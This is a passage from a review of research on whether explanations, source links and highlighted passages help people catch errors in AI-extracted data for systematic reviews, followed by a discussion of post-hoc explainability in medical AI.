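Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effects of written explanations from those of links to sources. They gave 308 people eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had known the answers. Participants saw a response to each question from an invented AI system that was right half the time. The response gave an answer alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both.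 The links led to real pages that were mostly accurate and relevant.

| Theta's response | People correct when Theta was right | People correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| With both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong, which is what a reviewer needs. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the benefit on wrong answers, but participants rated responses with both as the best justified and were more confident after seeing them. A software company that relied on user preferences would therefore probably choose a version that is worse for catching errors than sources alone.

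People followed Theta's wrong answers about two-thirds of the time even with sources alone. The researchers had chosen questions on which people tend to guess wrong, so these rates are a poor guide to how often reviewers, who can find the answer in the trial report, would follow wrong answers. The comparison between the four kinds of response is more informative than the rates.

Some explanations did help people notice errors. Of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, three contradicted themselves. In the Brazil question, Theta answered "yes" and then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million out of 430 million, just under half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions were unplanned rather than randomly assigned, so something else about those three questions may explain part of the difference.

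### Citations and trust

A citation can reassure people who never look at it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. The researchers gave some participants citations to relevant web pages and gave the others citations picked at random from the answers to earlier participants' questions.

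Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations had no more effect than one. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and checking meant only hovering over a citation number to see the web address. Participants who checked random citations trusted the answer about as much as those who saw no citations (7.55 compared with 7.73). Overall, people who checked gave lower trust ratings, but this may be because readers with doubts check more.

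*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a randomised experiment on a representative sample of the US population. Links and citations, even incorrect or invented ones, raised trust in AI search results, and people with more trust spent less time evaluating the results. The experiment measured trust, not reliance, so it does not show whether citations led anyone to accept a wrong answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* also warns that a displayed citation can replace careful checking.

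How many people look at a source seems to depend on how easy it is to reach. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. People who opened one were right in 37.0% of the cases where Theta was wrong, compared with 24.2% when they had links and ignored them. Participants chose whether to click, so the links may not fully explain the difference. People opened sources much more often in the fact-checking study *Show me the evidence*, where two passages were one click away inside the tool. According to a thesis that summarises it, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three opened none.

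The participants and tasks differed, but the contrast suggests that extraction software should display the passage itself. A page number alone may act like the citations in Ding and colleagues' study, making a value look checked when nobody has opened the page. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), which tests ways to mark how factual a chatbot's answers are, describes the best design for source indicators as still unclear.

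### Why passages and explanations have different effects

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had found the difference between passages and explanations before the CSIRO experiment, in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. The claims came from a game in which players wrote statements, based on Wikipedia, to fool one another. Each person judged 20 claims with one of five kinds of help, which included ten Wikipedia paragraphs, an explanation by GPT-3.5 based on those paragraphs, and both together. GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

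On average, people were right 73% of the time with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation, compared with 59% without help. They took 1.0 minute per claim with the explanation and 2.5 minutes with the paragraphs. The results differed greatly depending on whether the explanation was right.

| Help given | People correct where the explanation was right | People correct where the explanation was wrong |
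|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

On claims where the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people with no help. Those who also had the paragraphs spent longer than any other group and did worse on these claims than people with the paragraphs alone. With only 16 people in each group, this last difference could be due to chance.

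One reason for the difference is that a passage contains no verdict, so readers have to check the answer against it themselves. An explanation gives them the result of that comparison. Irons and colleagues connect this to older research on automation, which found that people usually benefit when machines gather information for them but are less able to notice mistakes when machines make the decision. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) supports this account with ten experiments in which people rated the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences, with or without search results, selected evidence, reasoning, a verdict or a confidence score from an AI assistant. More leading help, with verdicts and confidence scores, caused over-reliance, while search results and evidence alone did not.

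A retrieved passage and a model's explanation also differ in where their content comes from. The investigators wrote the sentence about sealed opaque envelopes before any model read it. A model writes its explanation to fit its answer, so a wrong answer tends to come with an argument in its favour. A retrieved passage can also mislead, but its wording and headings may conflict with the extracted entry.

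The advantage of passages depends on whether they contain the evidence. Si and colleagues' ten paragraphs contained all the evidence needed for 81.5% of the claims, and people did considerably worse on the rest. Longer passages also take more time to read, which explains much of the difference between the 2.5 minutes per claim in that study and the 33 seconds per answer at CSIRO.

One response is to hide the model's value until the reviewer has read the passage and reached an answer, much as EviSearch's verifier does. *PaperTrail* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing the evidence behind answers about research papers, cites a controlled study in which withholding direct answers reduced over-reliance. But this often slowed people down and did not reliably improve their judgement of when to rely on the AI.

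### Explanations that make errors cheap to see

There is a good argument that explanations can improve checking. An explanation adds details to the model's answer, and when the answer is wrong, those details are more likely to be false or to conflict with one another. If spotting the conflict takes a reader less effort than finding the answer, the explanation exposes the error. This is consistent with the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations that were easy to verify reduced over-reliance. It is also consistent with the study by Si and colleagues. When participants who had only the explanation correctly overruled it, 40.7% of the reasons they gave were that it contradicted itself.

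The weakness of the argument is that most wrong explanations do not give themselves away. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people agreed with about 73% of the wrong answers that came without an explanation. The agreement rates for consistent and contradictory explanations were 83.3% and 69.7%, so a share x of contradictory ones would cancel out the harm when

83.3 − 13.6x = 73.2

which gives x = 0.74. About three-quarters of the wrong explanations would have to contradict themselves before explanations did no harm on wrong answers, and in the experiment only a quarter did. The calculation is rough, because it assumes that contradictions would have the same effect on other questions.

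Designers can try to expose conflicts by having the model generate arguments for both sides. Si and colleagues showed people one GPT-3.5 explanation of why a claim was true and another of why it was false. On claims where the single explanation had been wrong, accuracy rose from 35% with that explanation to 56% with both. On the other claims it fell from 87% to 73%, because the model could also generate persuasive arguments for the wrong side. In one case, GPT-3.5 made up a baseball manager's place in the record books. Two-sided explanations did no better than the Wikipedia paragraphs.

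In data extraction, a mismatch between the trial report and the form can reveal an error even if the model does not contradict itself. Suppose the software shows the form's requirement, such as "12 weeks", directly above the heading of the column that the value came from. If the model has entered -3.8 from the wrong column, the reviewer sees "12 weeks" above "24 weeks". If it has entered 0.6 as the standard deviation, the reviewer sees "SD" above "SE". A sentence such as "The results table gives a mean change of -3.8 in the drug arm" is true and well written, but it omits the time point, which would reveal the mistake. This display would not help with the football question, where the model left out a field goal, because the reader has to find the third one in the text.

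## Trials with systematic reviewers

Most participants in the experiments on explanations were students or members of the public, and few worked with trial reports. Several research teams have instead tested software with people experienced in systematic reviews. These studies are closer to real data extraction, but most compare one whole workflow with another, so it is hard to tell what effect the explanations had.

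### Links that people place

The Data Abstraction Assistant predates language models. It shows an article beside the extraction form and lets a person attach a marker to the text that supports each answer. The markers serve the same purpose as highlighted source passages, but a person chooses them.

Li (2025), in *Develop, Test, and Disseminate a New Technology to Modernize Data Abstraction*, describes a randomised trial of the software with 26 pairs of people. The more experienced member of each pair had written at least three published systematic reviews. Each pair extracted data from six articles, two by each of these approaches, in random order:

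- **Verification with links.** The less experienced person filled in the form and marked the source of every answer. The more experienced person then checked the answers with the markers in view.
- **Ordinary verification.** The pair did the same without the software.
- **Independent extraction.** Both people filled in the form separately, then compared their answers and settled the differences.

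Saldanha, Smith and colleagues report in *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy* that the forms had a median of 121 items per article. The researchers checked entries against an answer key that two experienced reviewers had prepared, and counted omissions and wrong entries as errors. Participants recorded their own times. The final results, from 2019, are below, with 95% confidence intervals (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) in brackets.

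| | Verification with links | Ordinary verification | Independent extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items with errors | 17% | 16% | 15% |
| Errors in a form of 121 items | About 21 | About 19 | About 18 |
| Odds of an error with links, relative to this approach | | 1.08 (0.99 to 1.17) | 1.12 (1.03 to 1.22) |
| Time per article with links, relative to this approach | | 20 minutes longer (1 to 40) | 46 minutes shorter (26 to 66) |

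The links did not reduce errors. The interval for the comparison with ordinary verification starts at 0.99, so the data are hardly compatible with any useful benefit and do not rule out some harm.

This comparison comes closer than the other trials with reviewers to isolating the effect of a source link, because the pairs, the forms and the order of work were the same with and without the software. But the software also displayed the article next to the form and copied text into it, so the links were not the only difference. The researchers also counted errors in the finished forms, which reflect both what the first person entered and what the second person corrected, so links could have helped one person and hindered the other.

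The result is less surprising given that the person who extracted the data also placed the links. Someone who misreads the column and enters -3.8 for the 12-week result in the invented trial will also mark the cell containing -3.8. The marker then leads the checker to the wrong column, where the number matches. If the first person overlooks a result, there may be no marker.

### Verification and independent extraction

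The trial also gives a second estimate of how much accuracy is lost by choosing verification over independent extraction. In the 2006 experiment by Buscemi and colleagues, verification produced about 20% more errors, according to the trial's protocol, *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*. The gap was smaller in this trial, with errors in 16% of items under verification and 15% under independent extraction, or about one extra error per article. The newer estimate is probably more reliable because the older experiment had only four extractors and one review topic.

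Independent extraction also took about 66 minutes longer per article than ordinary verification (the sum of the two time differences in the table). The researchers concluded that teams may need it only for complex items. Cochrane training material still requires it for outcome data, but the two positions overlap because outcome data include many of the complex items. An average over 121 items could also hide a larger benefit for the few numbers that enter the meta-analysis, where errors matter most.

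The error rates are fairly reliable, but the times are less so. Saldanha and colleagues' conference report on the same trial gave error rates of 18%, 17% and 17%, and both kinds of verification took about 90 minutes per article. Independent extraction took 52 minutes longer (33 to 71). The extra 20 minutes for links therefore appeared only in the final analysis, and its confidence interval almost includes zero.

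### Links that software places

Twenty minutes spread over 121 items is about ten seconds per item, a plausible time for placing a marker. But the figure is a net cost:

extra time = time spent placing links − time the links save the checker

If people spent 30 minutes placing links, for example, the links saved the checker 10 minutes. If they spent 20, the links saved no time. When software places the links, people spend almost no time on that step and the team keeps whatever time the links save, but the net total of 20 minutes doesn't show how much that is.

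Elicit argues that reviewers lose much of the time AI saves them if they have to search the article for every value, but that links in its own product put each source one click away, "so verification doesn't offset time savings". This is sensible, but the company's announcement gives no checking times to support it. The announcement cites a randomised non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than an established one by more than a set margin. However, it cites the trial for how often Elicit invents data, not for how quickly or how well people check its entries.

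There is little reason to expect automatic links to reduce errors when links placed by people did not. Checkers in the Data Abstraction Assistant trial already didn't have to place the links themselves, because a colleague had done it. Automating the links also removes a small safeguard, since a person who marks a source has to look at the passage again, while a program can find a matching number after the model has answered.

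Automatic links can also change from one run to the next. Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues tested Elicit on articles from seven reviews in the life and environmental sciences. Repeated runs agreed on 90% of the values but on only 46% of the supporting quotations. Several sentences in an article may support the same value, so a different quotation is not necessarily worse, but two reviewers who run the same extraction may check the same value against different evidence.

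### Suggested judgements in RobotReviewer

RobotReviewer is a machine-learning program that assesses risk of bias, the chance that flaws in a trial's design or conduct distorted its results. It suggests a judgement for each item and highlights the text that most strongly supports that judgement. Its developers trained it on articles paired with the judgements and quotations that Cochrane reviewers had recorded.

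Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials*, asked 41 volunteers to assess four trial reports each. Two-thirds of the volunteers had completed at least five systematic reviews. For each report, the volunteers rated four items, including allocation concealment, as "low" or "high/unclear" risk of bias and marked the text that justified each rating. RobotReviewer's suggestions were already filled in for two of the four reports, chosen at random.

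Assessments took a mean of 755 seconds with the suggestions and 824 without, a saving of 8%. After allowing for differences in speed between participants and analysing the times on a logarithmic scale, the researchers estimated a relative time of 0.75 (0.62 to 0.92), a saving of 25%. The 25% figure describes the typical proportional saving. The times varied greatly, and a few very long assessments can dominate the means.

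Participants left 301 of the 328 suggested judgements unchanged (92%, although the paper reports 91%). They kept 202 of the 328 sets of highlights (62%), edited 113 and replaced 13. The researchers had no answer key, so the study cannot show whether people accepted the judgements because the judgements were correct. The highlights scored 0.90 for recall and 0.87 for precision, but these scores were measured against each participant's final version, so any highlight left unchanged counted as correct.

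Soboczenski and colleagues argue that participants did not simply approve the program's suggestions. Assessments with suggestions still took more than 12 minutes on average, and people edited more than a third of the highlights. This is reasonable evidence that they read the highlighted text, but weaker evidence that they would have noticed a wrong judgement. Reviewers can delete an irrelevant sentence after reading only that sentence, but to discover that staff at one hospital opened the envelopes early, they would have to read text that the program did not highlight. Some participants raised this worry themselves, including one who saw a "risk that reviewers would only focus on suggested text".

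The suggestions may also have influenced the ratings, because reviewers who rate trials without seeing earlier ratings often agree less than 92% of the time. For instance, agreement on the randomisation process was 80% in the comparison with published Cochrane ratings of 40 trials. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because RobotReviewer combines the ratings "high" and "unclear", which makes agreement more likely.

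Arno and colleagues (2022) later tested the program in working systematic reviews, in a randomised non-inferiority trial that did measure accuracy. For each study, one of the two reviewers received a form filled in by RobotReviewer and the other received a blank form. Seven review teams completed the trial, which covered 145 studies. Assessments were accurate in 88.8% of cases with the program's help and 90.2% without it. The difference of 1.4 percentage points met the trial's standard for non-inferiority, although the confidence interval ran from 9.3 points worse to 6.5 points better. The estimated average saving of 1.4 minutes was too uncertain to show that the program saved time.

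The result is reassuring about the program as a whole. But in both studies, one group saw the suggested judgement together with its highlights, and the comparison group saw neither. If the highlights helped reviewers catch some wrong judgements but the suggestions misled them in other cases, the two effects could have cancelled out.

### Candidate sentences in ExaCT

ExaCT, which also predates language models, extracts 21 basic characteristics of a trial, such as the sample size, dose and registration number. For most of them, it shows up to five candidate sentences, with the most likely first, and highlights the relevant words.

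Gates, Gates and colleagues (2021), in *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials*, tested ExaCT on 75 trials with three experienced reviewers. Each reviewer extracted data from 25 trials by hand, verified a colleague's extraction of another 25, and corrected ExaCT's output for the remaining 25. No reviewer worked on the same trial twice, so the ExaCT task was not made faster by earlier reading of the same article.

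| Task | Median time per trial | Total for 75 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting by hand | 16.4 minutes | 21.6 hours |
| Verifying a colleague's extraction | 8.0 minutes | 10.7 hours |
| Checking and correcting ExaCT's output | 13.8 minutes | 17.9 hours |

ExaCT saved the first reviewer 17% of the time needed to extract the data by hand. But correcting its output took about two-thirds longer in total than verifying a colleague's work, even though ExaCT provided highlighted sentences, probably because its output needed so many corrections. For the typical item, ExaCT's answer was fully correct in only 48% of trials. For the sample size, the top sentence was relevant in 32 of the 68 trials where ExaCT found an answer, and at least one of the five sentences was relevant in 43. Reviewers often found the right part of the article sooner, but then had to add or change the data themselves.

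Checking time therefore depends on both the accuracy of the entries and the quality of the highlights. A current language model makes far fewer mistakes on plain characteristics, so checking its entries might take closer to eight minutes than fourteen. If so, a new tool's shorter checking time could be credited to better highlights when it was due to more accurate entries.

Gates and colleagues provide useful evidence on time, but their study does not show whether the highlights helped anyone catch an error. They did not measure whether the corrected data were accurate, and the reviewers who worked by hand had neither suggested values nor highlights. None of the 21 items was a numerical result.

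### A language model inside six reviews

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared AI-assisted data extraction with extraction done entirely by people in six ongoing systematic reviews. In the AI-assisted method, a version of Claude (2.1, 3 Opus or 3.5 Sonnet, all now superseded) filled in the form and a person verified the entries. Adjudicators then assessed 9,341 data items from 63 studies without knowing which method had produced each answer.

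| | AI extraction checked by a person | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% (90.4 to 91.6) | 89.0% (88.3 to 89.6) |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% (88.6 to 90.1) | 86.5% (85.7 to 87.3) |
| Items with major errors | 2.5% (2.2 to 2.8) | 2.7% (2.4 to 3.1) |
| Errors per study of about 148 items | About 13 | About 16 |

Omissions were the most common error with both methods. The AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although the researchers found it hard to track time consistently.

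The figures support the conclusion that a checked model can do about as well as people working alone, but they are weaker evidence that it does better. The confidence intervals are about as narrow as they would be if all 9,341 items were independent, but a confusing table or a tired reader can cause several errors in the same study, so the true uncertainty is larger. Even with the published intervals, the difference in major errors could be due to chance.

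The choice of reference standard could also affect the comparison. The preprint *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* describes the standard as "enhanced human data extraction". If the researchers built it by improving the human team's own data, any mistake left in it would count in favour of the human method, which would make the AI-assisted method's good result more convincing.

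The two methods gave the same answer for 77.2% of items and different answers for the other 22.8%. Their error rates were 9.0% and 11.0%, so errors by either method could affect at most 20.0% of items. On at least 2.8% of items, or about 260, the answers must therefore have differed even though both counted as correct. This means a checker will see some disagreements where neither method made an error.

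The study's main limitation as evidence about explanations is that the comparison group had no AI entries to check. The abstract describes the AI-assisted method as extraction by Claude followed by human verification, and does not mention highlighted passages, quotations or written reasons. If the checkers did see such material, the study cannot show what it added.

The 91.0% accuracy after checking does not show how well people checked, because it also depends on how many mistakes the model made. The checkers would have removed only a tenth of the errors if the model alone had been right 90% of the time, but 70% of them if it had been right 70% of the time. To judge an explanation, researchers also need the accuracy before checking and the number of correct entries that checkers changed to incorrect ones.

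### Trials from 2026

*Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised crossover trial at a Japanese centre for infectious diseases. Five experienced reviewers (four doctors and a pharmacist) each reviewed four of six articles related to mpox. For some articles they received a summary by OpenAI's o3 model, which is now out of date, and for the others they worked from the PDF alone. For each article, they wrote a summary and an assessment and proposed a clinical action.

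The mean time was 27.5 minutes with the model's summary and 34.5 minutes without it. After adjusting for the reviewer and the article, the researchers estimated a saving of 7.9 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1.5 minutes slower to 17.3 minutes faster. Translation may account for part of any saving, because the articles were in English, the reviewers were native speakers of Japanese, and the model wrote its main points in Japanese. The comparison group could use translation software but no AI tools.

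Accuracy was 100% in both groups, but this is weak evidence. One specialist judged whether each summary conveyed the article's intended meaning, a much easier standard to meet than getting a standard deviation right. Only nine summaries had AI help, and nine successes out of nine are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about a third. The software gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each article, probably less than half of a typical one. The model's output contained no quotations or links to the source, so the trial tests the value of a summary but not of evidence for checking it.

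There is still little evidence from newer models. In October 2026, Xue and colleagues reported that people who checked ReviewPilot's entries against their sources corrected three values. They restored participant numbers in one review and, in the other, removed labels that the articles did not support. Source checks can therefore find real errors, but the study had no second group or answer key, so we cannot tell how many errors the checks missed.

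The protocol *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) describes a larger study, which will compare two teams on 100 trials of child health in Canada. One team will extract and verify data by hand. The other will extract data with Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, and have a person verify its entries against the same articles. An adjudicator who does not know which team produced an answer will settle disagreements. The researchers will also ask the model to find errors in its own extractions, which will help show whether a team could automate the checking too.

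The adjudicator will examine only the items on which the teams differ, so an error that both teams make will go unnoticed. This matters most for omissions, because two teams can easily overlook the same footnote. The protocol does not vary what the checkers see, so it will update the result from the six reviews but will not isolate the effect of an explanation.

### A model as the second extractor

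Some researchers avoid the risk of over-reliance by having a person extract the data without seeing the model's answers. The model extracts the same data independently, and a person then examines the differences. The model replaces one of the two people in independent double extraction.

In *Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi-automated second reviewer*, Elicit was right on 81.4% of items and the human reviewers on 86.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Whenever Elicit and the human reviewer gave the same answer, that answer was correct. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which the second human reviewer reconciles the first person's answers with the model's instead of extracting data. Elicit and ChatGPT scored between 88.8% and 92.2% on the study's measures,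 with seven invented answers, about 4% of the data.

Agreement between a person and a model may be better evidence that a value is correct than agreement between two models, because a person and a model probably share fewer weaknesses. Khan, Ayub and colleagues found that two models can miss the same items. A perfect record in one study still does not justify leaving every agreed value unchecked.

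The arrangement saves less time than verification, because one person still has to fill in the whole form. It also still requires explanations. If the person enters -4.2 and the model -3.8, whoever settles the difference needs to see both table cells with their headings. The advantage is that the disagreement is visible before anyone has read an argument for either answer.

### The CESAR platform trial

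By the time researchers publish a trial of an AI tool, developers have usually replaced the tool's model. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) describes a Cochrane project called CESAR that addresses this problem by testing AI tools for systematic reviews in an adaptive platform trial. In medicine, such a trial tests several treatments at the same time against one shared control group. The investigators can drop a treatment that performs badly and add a new one without starting again.

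Sharing a control group reduces the work. Testing four tools in separate trials, with 100 articles in each group, would require people to process 400 articles by the ordinary method. A platform could use the same 100 control articles for all four tools if it tested them at the same time. The results would also be easier to compare, since the articles and the scoring would be the same.

Tahmasebi and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which the main barrier to using automation tools was that reviewers did not know enough about how well each tool performed. A platform trial could measure each tool's performance and keep the results current. To measure the effect of explanations, however, the investigators would have to enter two versions of the same tool that differ only in what the checker sees. Comparing Elicit with a rival would not isolate that effect, because the products differ in their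 models and prompts as well as their displays.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compared how many known errors experienced reviewers caught in the same AI-extracted values with and without an explanation. The Data Abstraction Assistant trial varied the links, but people had extracted the values. The CSIRO experiment varied the explanation and used known errors, but it tested members of the public on news articles. *Human versus artificial intelligence for data extraction in systematic literature reviews*, a 2026 overview of recent studies, concludes that human oversight remains essential because errors in complex outcomes are common. Such errors are a good reason to have people check the data, but they don't show that checking works.

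The missing experiment would start with one fixed set of AI entries from real trial reports and a carefully prepared answer key. The researchers would randomly assign reviewers to check those entries with:

- the article alone
- the article and highlighted source passages
- the article and the model's written reasons
- the article and a confidence flag

Every group needs the full article, because reviewers have it in practice. The researchers would report the share of errors caught, the share of correct values changed and the time taken, separately for each kind of value. A highlight might help reviewers catch a result taken from the wrong column but not an omission, and an overall average would not show this difference.

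A standard formula gives a rough idea of the size required. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catching a share p₁ of the errors and a share p₂, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

errors to check. For an improvement from 75% to 85%, n is about 250. If one entry in ten is wrong, each group has to check about 2,500 entries, which is 17 trial reports with forms as long as those in the six reviews. The real number would be higher, because errors that the same reviewer checks are not independent.

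Rare errors are harder to study. If one entry in 200 has a standard error in place of a standard deviation, finding 250 natural examples would take 50,000 entries per group. Researchers would have to plant most of the errors, and putting many in one form could make reviewers more alert than they are at work. Spreading them over long forms would reduce this problem, but experienced reviewers would have to spend more time checking.

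## The limits of after-the-fact explanation in healthcare

Researchers have argued for years about whether explanations make medical AI safer. Most of the debate concerns models that diagnose patients or predict their risks, and explanations produced by separate software after the model has answered. A typical explanation is a heat map, or saliency map, which colours the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a diagnosis. Feature attribution on a trial report applies the same idea to text, so the criticism of heat maps matters to review teams too.

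### The argument against post-hoc explanation

The best-known criticism is *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam. Their argument has four steps:

1. A post-hoc explanation only approximates how the model reached its output.
2. An approximation cannot vouch for a single output. It may be wrong about this particular patient, and even a true account of the model's workings would not show that the diagnosis is right.
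3. Clinicians fill the gap with a plausible story, often one that fits what they already believe.
4. Safety should therefore rest on validation, which means testing how well the model performs, and not on explanations of individual outputs.

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reject the conclusion but accept that the gap exists for images. Suppose a heat map colours the area around a kidney. The clinician recognises a kidney and assumes the model did too, but the model may have responded to something else in the same pixels. According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi and her co-authors still see a use for explanations of a model's behaviour across many patients.

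Explanations can reassure people without informing them. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment in which explanation methods gave reassuring results for untrained models. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a comparison in which heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease on X-rays. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* adds that explanation methods are unstable and that few researchers have validated them in clinical use.

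Ghassemi does want some transparency. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, she argues that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong. For a review team, the equivalent would be a warning that the model often misreads plots. This would describe the model's track record rather than explain how it reached a particular value.

The argument gives good reason to distrust an individual heat map. But the conclusion that explanations cannot make an individual decision safer also depends on the assumption that an explanation helps only if it describes the model accurately.

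### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should replace opaque models instead of explaining them. An explanation that matched a model's calculations completely would be the model, and nobody would need the original, so Rudin concludes that any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%, and users cannot tell which cases those are.

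This shows that a separate explanation must be incomplete, but it can still be true. For example, "Deleting this sentence changes the answer" can be a true statement about a model without describing the whole model. But incomplete explanations can also mislead. In one of Rudin's examples, a model uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a second model meant to explain the first could reproduce most of its predictions using race, wrongly suggesting that the first model used race too. In another example, heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on one photograph of a dog, because they show which part of the image the model used but not how it used it.

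Rudin's alternative is a model simple enough to read. One method searches for the list of if-then rules with the lowest cost:

cost = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, a rule stays in the list only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Florida, this method produced three rules about age, sex and earlier offences. They predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs. Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, regulators should forbid an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. Grote compares several responses to opacity in medical machine learning and also considers interpretability by design the most promising.

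Rudin's strongest evidence comes from data that are already in columns with clear meanings. A trial report is made up of prose, tables and plots, and no short list of rules can find the right mean change in it. Rudin's proposal does work for parts of data extraction. Once the model has located a standard error and the number of people analysed, ordinary software can calculate the standard deviation with a visible formula. Simple rules can also flag a trial arm with more people analysed than randomised. But people may not check the steps carefully even when they can see them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute describes a study in which people were less likely to catch obvious errors by a transparent model than by an opaque one.

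### Replies to the critics

Hatherley and colleagues point out that human experts' explanations often don't match how they actually reached their judgements, and that people rely on them anyway. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) similarly notes that confirmation bias affects human experts as well as people who read AI explanations. The comparison is fair, but it supports AI explanations less than its proponents suggest. Systematic reviewers do not trust one another's explanations, which is why they have a second person extract the important data. A model that misreads a type of table can also repeat the mistake in every trial, while a person's temporary lapse affects only a few.

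Evidence that unfaithful explanations can still be useful is a more direct challenge. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which heat maps made radiologists working with AI 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions. They were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. An explanation can therefore improve decisions about single patients even if it only approximates the model. Hatherley and colleagues accept that other experiments found no benefit or some harm, and that researchers do not yet know which conditions matter.

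Explanations can also help people audit a model. Rudin describes a neural network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which identified the type of equipment, not the patient's anatomy. Rudin concedes that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this. Cinà and colleagues argue that clinicians who notice odd reasons for individual predictions can report them, and that developers can discard an implausible model before testing it on patients. They add that a hospital can require both explanation and validation instead of choosing between them. Their argument is largely compatible with Ghassemi and colleagues' position, because an audit looks for patterns across many outputs. But auditing with explanations is not a reliable safeguard by itself, since Hatherley and colleagues also cite a study in which explanations failed to reveal misleading correlations that users did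 not already suspect.

Another defence of explainability is that people can contest an automated decision only if they know how the system made it. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects this and other arguments. A common rebuttal is that the right to an explanation in European data protection law appears only in a recital, which is not binding. In any case, the law's rule on automated decisions covers those with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and copying a mean from a published trial has no such effect.

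A review team is still accountable for the data it reports. If a trial's investigators complain that a review has misreported their result, the team must be able to show the source passage, the column definition and who accepted the value. It can do this without explaining how the model works. Hatherley and colleagues also recommend combining post-hoc explanations with "institutional explanations", which describe how a company designed its system and why people should trust it.

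### Clinicians who saw biased predictions

Jabbour and colleagues (JAMA, 2023) tested whether explanations keep clinicians from being misled by a faulty model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

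Participants first assessed two patients without AI. They then saw AI predictions for six more, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see image explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
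|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | -11.3 (-15.5 to -7.2) | -9.1 (-13.2 to -4.9) |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The study therefore does not rule out that explanations helped, but even a 7.2-point gain would have recovered only part of the accuracy lost to bias. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

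Accuracy fell far more with a biased model than it rose with a standard one. If a share s of predictions were biased, the gains and losses without explanations would cancel out when

2.9 × (1 − s) = 11.3 × s

which gives s = 0.20. The AI would do more harm than good if over a fifth of its predictions were as biased as those in the study. Unlike the written explanations in several experiments with the public, the images showed no sign of making people worse at handling wrong answers. They may simply have had little influence in either direction.

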